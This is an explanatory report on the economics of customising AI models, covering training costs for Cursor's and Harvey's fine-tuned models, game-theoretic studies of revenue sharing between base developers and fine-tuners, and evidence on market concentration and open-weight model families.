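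Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. If the shares for both versions are comparable, Cursor went from using about three times as much computing as went into the base model to nearly six times as much. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a newer version of CursorBench, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.6% and 64.8% at two settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents.

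In the same announcement, Cursor said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. Cursor's own training already accounted for most of the computing behind its customised model, so building a base model was a smaller step than it sounds.

### Tenet

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a legal model that Harvey trained with Fireworks, starting from Kimi K3. Like the diet-coaching firm, Harvey trained an adapter, but it used about 150 B300 chips for two months, or some 216,000 chip-hours. At Fireworks' list price of $15 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3.2 million, more than 20,000 times the price of a $150 run. Harvey may have paid less as a partner.

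The difference comes from how they were trained. The diet coach was trained on finished conversations, while Tenet had to attempt legal work in about 1,750 task environments. Each contained a short request like one a law-firm partner might make, a set of client documents, and a marking scheme with about 50 criteria on average. An attempt could take more than 1,000 steps and hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one pass through the training took about 10,000 attempts. Another model then marked the results.

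Harvey calls data from human experts "a crucial component" of the work. It combined expert material with public legal data and artificial data that people reviewed and corrected. Harvey doesn't say what this cost, but if each environment took ten hours of a lawyer's time, the total would be 17,500 hours, or nearly nine lawyers working for a year.

The main test used tasks from Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) that were held back from training. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks and the original Kimi K3 passed 10.8%, according to Plushcap's summary of Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*. The Fireworks post puts the running cost at $5.92 per task for Tenet and $5.62 for the original.

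The nine-point gain is less certain than it looks. Harvey ran Tenet itself but took the original model's score from another company, Vals, whose test setup was slightly different. Moonshot AI reports that the unmodified Kimi K3 scored 26.7% on Artificial Analysis's version of LAB, higher than Tenet's score on Harvey's version. On another legal test, APEX Agents, Kimi K3's score rose from 58.8% to 67.5% without extra training when Harvey used its own tools and gave the model direct access to the files.

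Another of Harvey's experiments is better evidence that training helps, because the surrounding software stayed the same. The task was to search up to 80 million tokens of company documents for risks before a merger. The model GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the marking criteria before training and 60.1% after learning from its own more thorough attempts. Much of the improvement came from the model handing more of the reading to helper agents, which it had done too rarely before.

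Performance on contract work was harder to improve. On a version of LAB that covers contract drafting, review and negotiation, Tenet gained two percentage points, which Harvey describes as 20% more completed tasks. Those figures imply a rise from roughly 10% to 12%, or one more of the test's 50 tasks. A draft that misses one criterion out of fifty may still be useful to a lawyer, and Harvey's score was the best on that test. But after millions of dollars' worth of training, the model was still far from producing contracts that nobody needs to check.

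### Which changes are nearly free

A change of tone or format is nearly free if the firm already has suitable examples, starts from a well post-trained model and can run the result on shared servers. The diet coach meets the first two conditions. Even ten training runs at $150 each would cost the firm only $1,500, compared with perhaps $23,000 for reading the conversations and testing the coach properly. If the coach needs reserved chips, a month on the trillion-parameter model could cost more than all the work before launch.

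Training the coach to refuse a certain kind of request is just as cheap, but the firm still has to test its refusals widely, and cheaper training doesn't lower the cost of that testing.

To get better performance on long, difficult work, Cursor and Harvey both had to pay for realistic tasks, a reliable way to mark them and a great deal of computing. Before spending that money, a firm can test whether a newer base model already does the work well enough.

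## How cheap customisation divides revenue between base developers and fine-tuners

The subscription price of an AI diet coach has to cover both the base model and the firm's work fine-tuning it. If fine-tuning gets cheaper, more of that price is left over. The firm could keep the difference, the base developer could charge more for its model, or competition could push the firm to lower its price for subscribers.

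### Complements and substitutes

Access to a base model and customisation are complements, like printers and ink. A customised product needs both, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Two base models of similar quality are substitutes, like two brands of ink. A fine-tuner needs only one, so a fall in the price of one lowers demand for the other.

Fine-tuning can also replace part of what a base model offers. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, use this formula for how well a model does a task:

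v = xᵅ · yᵝ · (b + z)ᵞ

Here x is the amount of text the user puts in, y is the amount the model writes, z is the amount of fine-tuning and b is the model's quality before fine-tuning. The exponents set how much each one matters. Fine-tuning multiplies the value of using the model, so fine-tuning and use are complements. But b and z are added, so a model with a higher b needs less fine-tuning to reach the same result. A firm that fine-tunes a model will therefore want to use it more, but may skip fine-tuning when a better base model comes out.

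### A thousand niches

Suppose there are 1,000 niches for AI products, such as diet coaching or checking leases. The yearly value of a finished product to its users is spread evenly across the niches, from nothing to $1 million. Each product needs access to a base model at price p and customisation at cost c, both per year. A niche gets a product only if its value is at least p + c. If there is only one base developer and it charges everyone the same price, its revenue is

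p × 1,000 × (1 − (p + c) / $1,000,000)

This is highest when p = ($1,000,000 − c) / 2. Rival developers with equally good models would instead undercut each other until access cost almost nothing. The results are:

| Customisation cost | Base developers | Access price | Niches served | Developer revenue | Left for fine-tuners and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | One | $250,000 | 250 | $62.5 million | $31 million |
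| $10,000 | One | $495,000 | 495 | $245 million | $123 million |
| $500,000 | Several rivals | About zero | 500 | About zero | $125 million |
| $10,000 | Several rivals | About zero | 990 | About zero | $490 million |

When customisation gets $490,000 cheaper, a developer with no rivals raises its price by $245,000, half the saving. Its revenue almost quadruples even though it has not improved its model. Fine-tuners and users also gain, but the developer takes two-thirds of the total benefit both before and after the change. Fine-tuners and users get all of the benefit if developers compete.

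The gain from cheap customisation goes to whichever layer is scarce. If base models are scarce, their developers get most of it. If good base models are plentiful, fine-tuners can keep the gain only if they are hard to replace. The only firm able to serve a niche, perhaps because nobody else has the right data, can keep most of the niche's value. If anyone can make an equally good product for $10,000, competition pushes the price down to about that level and users get the rest. The diet-coaching firm uses a free open-weight model, but a rival could fairly easily replace its 5,000 friendly conversations. Unless its brand or existing customers protect it, most of the benefit will probably go to people on diets.

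The assumption that niche values are evenly spread affects the access price but not who benefits from cheaper customisation. Suppose instead that most niches are small and a few are very valuable, so that doubling a product's total cost cuts the number of niches served to a quarter. A lone developer's best access price then equals the customisation cost, and falls with it. Its revenue still rises, because it would gain customers even if it kept its old price.

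The example leaves out several features of real markets. Running a model costs money, so access can't be free for long unless someone subsidises it. Base models differ in quality, so the developer of the best one can charge something even when it has rivals. And a large fine-tuner may be able to negotiate the price it pays.

### The fine-tuning game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, analyse such a negotiation. A "generalist" builds a base model and a "specialist" adapts it. They move in this order:

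1. They agree on the generalist's share of the revenue, δ, which is between 0 and 1.
2. The generalist pays to bring the model to performance level α₀.
3. The specialist pays to raise it to α₁, or leaves it at α₀.

They then sell the product and split the revenue r(α₁), which depends on its final performance. Their profits are

Generalist: δ · r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

Specialist: (1 − δ) · r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

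where φ₀ and φ₁ are what each spends. In their illustration, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue and builds a model with performance 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, before costs.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the specialist's decision. In their simplest case, revenue equals performance and costs rise with the square of the improvement. The generalist therefore spends c₀α₀² to build a model with performance α₀, and the specialist spends c₁(α₁ − α₀)² to raise it to α₁. The specialist receives a share 1 − δ of the revenue and keeps improving the model until the next improvement would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, so it adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁). By the same reasoning, the generalist, whose share is δ, builds a model with performance δ/(2c₀). Each improves the model more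 when its share is larger.

This is why a generalist may want to give the specialist some of the revenue. Let c₀ be 1 and c₁ be 0.1, so that the same improvement costs the specialist a tenth as much. If the generalist takes all the revenue, the specialist does nothing, final performance is 0.5 and the generalist's profit is 0.25. If the generalist takes 53%, performance rises to 2.63 and its profit to 1.32, which is the most it can make even if it can dictate the split. As fine-tuning becomes almost free, the share it would choose for itself falls towards a half. But if improvements cost the specialist at least as much as the generalist, a generalist that could dictate the split would keep all the revenue.

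Usually neither side can dictate the split, because either can walk away and leave both with nothing. Laufer and colleagues compare several rules for dividing the revenue. Under a rule that makes the worse-off party as well off as possible, the base developer's share is about one-third when fine-tuning is almost free and approaches two-thirds when it is extremely expensive. Two other standard bargaining rules also lead to sharing at both extremes, but a rule that maximises total profit gives nearly everything to the party with the lower costs. Laufer and colleagues present these rules as proposals, not as predictions of what firms will agree.

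A firm that can cheaply make a model friendlier can't cheaply build one, but the simple case ignores this and so favours the specialist too much. It assumes that the specialist's cost depends only on how much it improves the product, so a specialist with low costs could start from nothing and still do well. If it could dictate the terms, it would pay the generalist nothing. Laufer and colleagues drop this assumption about cost in some of their more general results.

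The timing is also unrealistic for many deals. Moonshot had already built Kimi K2.5 when Cursor chose it. Moonshot couldn't recover its training costs by refusing to deal, so almost any payment above the cost of serving Cursor was better than none. Cursor could also have used other models if talks failed. Both points favour the fine-tuner, at least until the developer has to decide whether to pay to train another model. Finally, many developers charge for use or publish their weights instead of taking a share of revenue.

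### Contribute, free-ride or abstain

With many specialists, one that walks away only reduces the base model's reach, and the others can still make deals. Laufer and colleagues show that much of a specialist's decision depends on two questions about the unmodified model. Would the specialist's share of revenue cover its costs if it sold the model as it is? And would a small improvement bring it more revenue than it costs? In symbols, the conditions are

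(1 − δ) · r(α₀) > φ₁(α₀; α₀)

(1 − δ) · r′(α₀) > φ₁′(α₀; α₀)

where the dash means the change from a small improvement. This gives four cases:

| Profitable unmodified? | Small improvement pays? | Specialist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Contributes: improves the model and sells it |
| Yes | No | Free-rides: sells it as it is |
| No | Yes | Contributes or abstains |
| No | No | Abstains |

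The result holds if the specialist's profit has a single peak as it invests more, which rules out cases where profit falls at first and rises later.

Suppose the dieting app would earn $100,000 a year with an unmodified model and a written instruction to be friendly. The firm keeps 80% of that and spends $30,000 building the coach into its app, so it makes $50,000 and should go ahead. It should also fine-tune the model if the next $1,000 of work would bring in more than $1,250 of revenue, and otherwise free-ride with the unmodified model.

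A coach that calculates insulin doses might belong in the third row. The cost of medical checks would make it unprofitable to sell without fine-tuning, and each small improvement might reduce the loss without making the coach profitable. The firm then has to work out whether any amount of training it can afford would make the coach profitable.

Cheaper customisation turns some free-riders and abstainers into contributors. A better base model can lead contributors to stop contributing, because there may be little left for them to improve. The game represents performance as a single number, so a friendlier but less careful coach counts as better if it sells better. A later version of the game adds spending on safety.

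### When rival fine-tuners improve together

Qian and colleagues study two fine-tuners that compete for the same users and depend on the same base developer. The developer first sets a price for fine-tuning, p_F, and a price for each use of the finished model, p_I. Each fine-tuner i then chooses an amount of training data, Vᵢ. Its product's quality, qᵢ, is the base model's quality plus Vᵢ. After seeing each other's quality, the fine-tuners set their own prices, pᵢ. Demand for fine-tuner i's product, where j is its rival, is

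dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θ_p(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

The two θ terms set how readily users switch to a cheaper or better product. The profits are

Developer: the sum over both fine-tuners of p_I·dᵢ + p_F·Vᵢ − c_F·Vᵢ²

Fine-tuner i: (pᵢ − p_I)·dᵢ − p_F·Vᵢ − c_V·Vᵢ²

Here c_F measures the developer's computing costs and c_V the fine-tuner's cost of preparing data.

When computing costs fall, the developer's profit and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) always rise. The fine-tuners' profits fall if costs start above a certain level and rise if costs start below it.

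A numerical case makes the reason clearer. Set θ_p to 1, θ_q to 3, c_V to 2.5 and the base model's quality to zero, then let c_F fall from 10 to 2. Solving the equations gives these changes:

- The developer's profit rises by about 12%.
- Consumer surplus rises by about 24%.
- Each fine-tuner's profit falls by about 12%.

The developer lowers its fine-tuning price, and both fine-tuners respond by training on more than twice as much data. Each earns 24% more from sales after paying for use of the model, but spends more than twice as much on fine-tuning and data. Both improve equally, so neither gains an advantage, but a firm that held back would lose users to its rival. Profits stop falling only when c_F reaches about 0.7.

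The size of the loss depends heavily on how strongly users respond to differences in quality. With θ_q and c_V both set to 1, the same fall in computing costs reduces each fine-tuner's profit by only about 3%. Qian and colleagues also find that stronger competition on quality always helps the developer and hurts the fine-tuners. Stronger competition on price can raise the fine-tuners' profits, because the developer may lower its prices in response.

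For products like the diet coach, this effect is probably small by now. A training run costs about $150, so making it cheaper would hardly change how much data anyone uses. The effect is more plausible for legal or programming products, where firms spend millions on training and customers care about small differences in quality. If computing became much cheaper, Harvey could train a better model, but so could its competitors, and all of them might have to pay lawyers for more training tasks.

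Qian and colleagues assume a single developer that keeps its model on its own servers, but real fine-tuners also have other options. A firm using an open-weight model can choose where to buy computing, so the model's developer may collect neither fee. The race to improve could still happen, but more of the money would go to cloud hosts and data suppliers. The assumption that quality rises steadily with data is also doubtful, because a model can learn a friendly tone from a few examples but needs varied ones to learn harder skills.

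### Charging different buyers different prices

A lone developer in the niche example misses out on a lot of money by charging everyone the same price. If it knew what each niche was worth and could charge accordingly, it would serve 990 niches and take the whole $490 million. A real developer rarely knows this, but it can offer several plans and let buyers choose. Bergemann and colleagues find that the most profitable plans can combine a fixed fee with usage charges and have higher markups for heavier users.

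In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), a revised version of the work, the best plans are committed-spend contracts. A buyer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens, including those for fine-tuning, which the developer sells at cost. The developer profits from the price of the budget, so a low list price for fine-tuning is weak evidence that the fine-tuner gets most of the value.

Bergemann and colleagues also work out which buyers should fine-tune if the aim is to get the most total value after costs. Each buyer has a score, θ, based on how many tasks it has and how much they are worth. Fine-tuning makes sense only above a threshold proportional to

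b^(1−α−β−γ) · c_z^(1−α−β)

where c_z is the cost of a unit of fine-tuning. If α and β add up to 0.5 and this cost falls to a fiftieth, as customisation does in the niche example, the threshold falls to about a seventh. Many smaller buyers would then have reason to fine-tune. A better base model raises b and with it the threshold, so some of them would stop.

Open-weight models limit what a leading developer can charge, but more for some buyers than for others. In slides on the same topic, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin consider a leader that competes with open-source suppliers selling at cost. Buyers with low scores use the open models. Those with middle scores buy only from the leader, which gives them just enough quality that they don't want to add an open model. Those with the highest scores also buy only from the leader, and the open models don't affect how much they buy. Depending on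 the costs, any of these groups may be empty.

If this is right, the near-zero access price in the niche example would apply mainly to less valuable niches. But the result assumes that fine-tuning an open model brings no benefit. Cursor and Harvey, which sell to demanding professionals, both improved open-weight Kimi models by fine-tuning them. The leader's hold on valuable buyers is therefore probably weaker than the slides suggest, especially where an open model is almost as good as the leader's before fine-tuning.

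### The cost of switching base models

Competition between base developers helps a fine-tuner only if it can switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an established developer that has one fine-tuner as its customer and expects a rival to arrive later. As people use the fine-tuner's product, the fine-tuner learns how to adapt the established developer's model. That experience makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt next time, but doesn't help with the rival's. The information and tools that the established developer publishes, however, make both developers' models easier to adapt.

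When the two developers later charge the same price and are equally open, the fine-tuner stays if

k · Q₁ ≥ η₁

Q₁ is how much people used the product in the first period, k is how much the fine-tuner learned from each unit of use, and η₁ is how open the developer was. If experience makes the old model 30% more efficient to adapt and published tools make the new one 20% more efficient, the fine-tuner stays with the old model.

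The established developer's best strategy depends on k. If the fine-tuner learns little that is specific to the model, the developer charges a high fee, publishes as much as it can and lets the customer leave. If the fine-tuner learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less to make switching harder. If the fine-tuner learns a great deal, the developer may charge a low fee at first to encourage use, then recover the money by keeping the customer. A low access price may therefore be an investment in future revenue rather than a sign that base models have lost their value.

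Subsidies meant for fine-tuners can also end up with the developer. Xu and colleagues find that a small government subsidy for using the model can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the fine-tuner pays more than before. This happens when the subsidy makes the developer give up its low-fee strategy. In other cases, the subsidy benefits the fine-tuner, users and both developers.

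Xu and colleagues assume that the two base models are about equally capable, and that the fine-tuner considers only its current profit when deciding how much to invest. In practice, a much better model could justify switching, and a careful firm would try to avoid becoming dependent. Switching would mainly require the diet-coaching firm to repeat its safety tests. Cursor would lose more by switching, because it has spent far more on adapting one family of models.

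## Whether cheap customisation concentrates the market

A fine-tuner can threaten to switch base models only while several good ones are available. Cheap customisation could reduce the number of good base models. It lets developers sell a base model for use in many more products, and the extra sales may mostly benefit the developers that can spend the most on quality. But it also makes free and second-best models more useful, which could keep more developers in the market.

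### Measuring concentration at each layer

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by H gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

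Measured concentration depends on which layer of the industry one looks at. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) separates layers such as hardware, infrastructure, data and models. Suppose four base developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of their market. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, the same as for about 3.3 equal firms. A hundred equally large applications that run on those four models score only 100. The application market would look very competitive on its own, but a price rise by the largest developer might affect 40 applications at once.

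The hardware layer is even more concentrated. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition between AI developers, cites an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. That share alone puts the index above 9,600.

### Why a bigger market may not support more developers

The argument that cheap customisation concentrates the market has four steps:

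1. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many customers it has.
2. Cheap customisation lets each base model serve more products, so it widens the market.
3. In a wider market, it pays to spend more on quality.
4. The spending needed to compete therefore grows with the market, and few base developers survive.

The last two steps come from the economist John Sutton's 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose others, such as spending on research or advertising, and Sutton called these endogenous. The two kinds have different effects when a market grows.

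A simple model in Sutton's style makes the difference clear. Firms decide how much to spend on quality and then how much to sell. If N equally good firms share total sales of S, each earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost. New firms enter until those earnings only just cover the cost. If every firm has to spend the same fixed amount F, then

N = √(S / F)

and a market that grows a hundredfold has room for ten times as many firms.

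Now let firms choose their quality, and suppose a product that is 1% better costs β% more to develop. Each firm spends until a further improvement would cost more than it brings in. Combined with free entry, this gives

2(N − 1)² / N = β

The size of the market has dropped out of the equation. If β is 4.5, for example, the answer is four firms in any market large enough for competition on quality to begin:

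| Total sales | Firms if each must spend $1 billion | Firms if they compete on quality | Quality spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| $160 billion | 12 | 4 | $10 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 40 | 4 | $100 billion |

Nobody seems to have measured β for AI models, so the figure of four firms is only an illustration. A β of about 16 would give ten firms, because quality would be so expensive to raise that none would try very hard to outspend the others. The result also requires that buyers care a good deal about quality and that quality come mainly from fixed costs. The second condition holds less well than it did, because developers now also improve answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer, which adds a cost each time the model is used.

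Korinek and Vipra make a similar argument about AI. A developer pays a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost to adapt the model to each area of use, and a low cost each time someone uses it. One model can also serve many industries. Spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year, so the number of developers that a market of a given size could support was "shrinking fast". They add that the market was growing too, and that they couldn't tell whether it or the spending would grow faster. In Sutton's model, neither can outgrow the other for long, because the spending grows in response to the market.

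Korinek and Vipra also describe forces that have little to do with fine-tuning. Users tend to stay with the product they know. A developer with the best internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, which may widen its lead. But they expect weaker network effects than in social media, because people gain little when others join the same chatbot.

### Free weights

Pretraining is still expensive, but a fine-tuner may not have to help pay for it. Some developers publish their weights because they earn money elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons for Meta's early decision to release its Llama models. Meta made its money from advertising, so it lost no important revenue by giving a model away. It had also started late, and a model that was clearly behind the best would have attracted little attention if Meta had charged for it.

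Other developers have their own reasons for publishing open models. Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. AMD and Nvidia each published over 200 new open models in 2026, more than anyone else, to show off their chips, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the model-sharing site.

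Selling chips, cloud computing or advertising can therefore support more base models than selling model access could. This is a good answer to the claim that only a few developers can recover their costs, but it is weaker over the long run, since a developer will presumably stop publishing its weights when that no longer helps its main business.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. A developer that distils a leading model still needs its own pretrained model, but it can skip some of the trial and error that went into the leading model.

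In economic terms, some of what a leader spends on quality also improves its rivals. The model above can give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that whenever one developer improves by 1%, distillation improves each of its rivals by λ%. Only the remaining advantage wins customers, so the condition becomes

2(1 − λ)(N − 1)² / N = β

With β still at 4.5 and λ at 0.5, the market supports about six developers instead of four. If total sales are $160 billion, each developer spends about $4 billion on quality instead of $10 billion. Distillation therefore leads to more competition and less investment in better models.

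Followers can also save money by accepting lower quality. If β is 4.5, a developer that accepts 10% lower quality spends 38% less, and one that accepts 30% lower quality spends 80% less. This is consistent with what happened after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers whose models ranked above the original version by November 2024, and anyone could download several of those models.

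However, a follower needs access to a better model to distil from, and the leader can restrict that access or forbid distillation in its terms of use. A developer that learns mostly from the leader's outputs will also tend to stay behind. So distillation probably does more to increase the number of good base models than the number of developers competing for first place. That is enough for the diet-coaching firm, which needs only a good base model.

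Competing for first place still takes a lot of money, and few companies can spend that much. Elon Musk's xAI had the third-ranked model within 17 months of its founding, and Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

### Specialists

A weaker base model that is trained well for one field can rival a stronger general model in that field. On Cursor's own programming test, Cursor's training took Kimi K2.5 from far behind the leading closed models to roughly level with them. If this happens in many fields, customers have less reason to pay for the best general model, and developers of second-best base models can stay in business.

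But a $150 run that changes a model's tone would not have closed that gap. In demanding fields, the threat to the leading developers comes from heavy customisation, which isn't cheap. Light customisation can still hurt them at the lower end of the market, where a free model is good enough and only needs the right tone.

Specialists also can't replace base developers, because each specialist needs a model to start from. They can spread demand over more base models or all choose the same one, as Cursor and Harvey did with Kimi.

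### Has the market widened?

Customers are spending more. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that companies' yearly spending on using AI reached $177 billion in September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. By the same estimate, spending grew fivefold in 2024 and 3.9-fold in 2025. All three increases are faster than the threefold yearly growth in training costs that Korinek and Vipra reported for earlier years.

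Cheap customisation probably contributed little to this growth. Menlo Ventures attributes it mainly to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Programming tools and chatbots account for 76% of spending on AI applications. If cheap fine-tuning were driving the growth, spending would be spread more widely over diet coaches, lease checkers and many other small products, as in the earlier example of a thousand niches.

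There is better evidence that developers spend more as the market grows. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article about the Menlo Ventures report, gives the report's estimate of yearly spending on model development as $102.5 billion, or 58% of what companies spend on using AI. In the simple model, developers' combined spending on quality equals S/N, which is 25% of sales with four firms. A share of 58% would imply fewer than two firms.

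Today's business customers could not support many developers that spend at the current rate, especially since some of the $177 billion goes to application companies and cloud hosts. This is not a forecast, because the figure excludes sales to consumers, and developers are spending in expectation of much higher sales later.

### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 69% of companies' spending on using AI in 2026, up from 50% in 2025. It also estimates each developer's share of spending on access to models through programming interfaces (APIs). The table shows these shares and the index calculated from them. Where the listed shares don't add up to 100%, the table gives a range for the index, from its value if many tiny suppliers hold the rest to its value if a single supplier does.

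| Market | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' API spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21 | 2,770–2,914 |
| Companies' API spending, 2026 | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | 4,067–4,092 |
| US companies' spending on open models, 2026 | Kimi 61, DeepSeek 15, GLM 11, Llama 7, Qwen 3 | 4,125–4,134 |

By this measure, the market for model access became more concentrated in one year, going from the equivalent of about three and a half equal-sized firms to about two and a half, even as it grew more than fivefold. If the cost of competing had been fixed, that much growth should have made room for more developers. Sutton's theory explains this better, but with only one year of data, the rise in concentration could also be due to a few unusually good models from Anthropic.

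The exact shares are doubtful because Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic and surveyed only about 400 decision-makers at US companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, in which OpenAI had about 56% of companies' spending and Anthropic and Google were catching up. The two surveys put different firms in the lead, but both show a concentrated market. A 56% share alone puts the index above 3,100.

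A third kind of evidence is payment data from Ramp, a company that tracks what American businesses spend, reported in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. A business can pay several developers, so these figures are not market shares. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, or about half of those that paid for AI.

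Customers who already use two developers can move work between them fairly easily, which may be why prices are falling even though the market is concentrated. Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month. SpaceXAI's share of businesses rose by 2.2 percentage points in the same month, and Kharazian expects its growth to put more pressure on the other two developers.

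The leader has also changed. Korinek and Vipra report that products built on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By mid-2025, Menlo Ventures ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, so new spending can evidently shift market shares a lot without much switching. Kharazian finds that the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so the choices of a few large customers matter a great deal.

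### Base developers in the application layer

In programming, the largest application field, sales have become concentrated among the developers of the base models. The application layer still looked broad in late 2025, when Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 50 products with over $100 million in yearly revenue. Since then, yearly sales of base developers' own programming agents have grown from $1 billion to $24 billion, while those of other companies' programming products have grown 2.9-fold to $10 billion. By these figures, the base developers' share of the programming market rose from about 22% to 71% in one year.

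AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that competition will push the price of running a model down towards its cost, leaving little profit in selling access. Developers will therefore look for profit in finished products, in close involvement with their customers' operations and in making it harder for customers to leave. If so, a low concentration index for applications may not last in any field large enough to interest a base developer. The diet-coaching firm is probably safer than Cursor was, because its market is small.

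### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models limit concentration only if they are good enough to replace closed ones. Before fine-tuning, Kimi K2.5 scored low on Cursor's test, which suggests a large gap between open-weight and closed models on hard programming work, though Kimi K2.5 is no longer Moonshot's newest model.

According to 岳, customers paid an average of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models, over five times the roughly $0.13 they paid for open ones. The price of open models was about a third of what it had been a year earlier. Part of the gap between closed and open prices may come from the type of work, because a company that only wants to sort emails can use a small, cheap model.

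Open models' share of US companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. These figures are consistent, because at the average prices of open and closed models, 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending. Companies are using open models for a growing share of their work, but mostly for work they don't pay much for. Closed models have kept the valuable part of the market, much as Bergemann and colleagues predicted in their slides for the most demanding buyers.

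### Counting derivatives

A derivative is a published model made from an existing one. By August 2026, Hugging Face had counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, according to the passage quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models came second with 82,506. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, so more than a quarter of the total probably dates from 2026.

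Alibaba itself claims over 300,000 derivatives, about twice as many, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Neither number measures market share, and Hugging Face warns that its data leaves out API use and models that companies run privately.

Many derivatives aren't customised in any useful sense. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 Qwen derivatives that are conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If the total includes all of them, almost a fifth of the derivatives are mainly the same model in a different format. 85.6% of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads, so most derivatives probably have hardly any users.

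Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, while those with over 100 billion account for 1%. This helps explain a disagreement about which open models matter. In early 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* described the adoption of Kimi and other newcomers as quite limited and Qwen's overall lead as seemingly impossible to overturn. Yet by September, US companies were spending 61% of their open-model budgets on Kimi and 3% on Qwen. A company can download a small Qwen model and run it on its own computer without paying a host. Most companies can't run a trillion-parameter Kimi model themselves, so they pay a host for each token and may never download it.

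Recent figures for how many companies use fine-tuned models are scarce. Open models handle 19% of US companies' tokens, so fine-tuned open models can't account for more than that, and companies surely run many open models unmodified. This rough ceiling assumes that the survey properly covered models on companies' own machines. Some companies also fine-tune closed models, but the mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey suggests that most had a simpler way to get better results. In the previous year, 66% of teams had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

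If fine-tuned models do only a modest share of the work, cheap customisation can't be the main reason spending is so concentrated. The quality of the leading models and the cost of matching them are more likely causes. Cheap customisation could matter more later, particularly if open models become good enough for the valuable work.

### Dependence on a few open-weight families

Companies that fine-tune open models have largely shifted their dependence to a few model families, most of them Chinese. 岳 reports that Chinese models account for 89% of US companies' spending on open models. That spending has a concentration index of over 4,100, slightly higher than the index for API spending as a whole. The AI Wire adds that most American open releases with over 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models. Large American open models may therefore add little variety.

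Market share has shifted from one group of suppliers to another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) applied the squared-share index to downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. It found that the share held by large US companies such as Google and Meta fell steeply, while Chinese developers and people with no company affiliation gained. The leading model family could change again, since Kimi went from limited adoption to first place in spending within about a year.

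An open-weight developer with a large market share has less control over prices than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Moonshot, for example, can't raise the price of a model that a customer has already downloaded, and other hosts can offer the same weights. A fine-tuner depends on the developer mostly for the next version.

The developer's influence over how products behave is much greater. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when a developer releases weights without the data and code behind them, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Each decision spreads further as more companies use the same few models. Suppose ten diet-coaching firms fine-tune the same model, and its developer taught it to be careful when users mention fasting but not when they mention laxatives. All ten coaches could give the same dangerous answer,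 even though each has its own brand and style.

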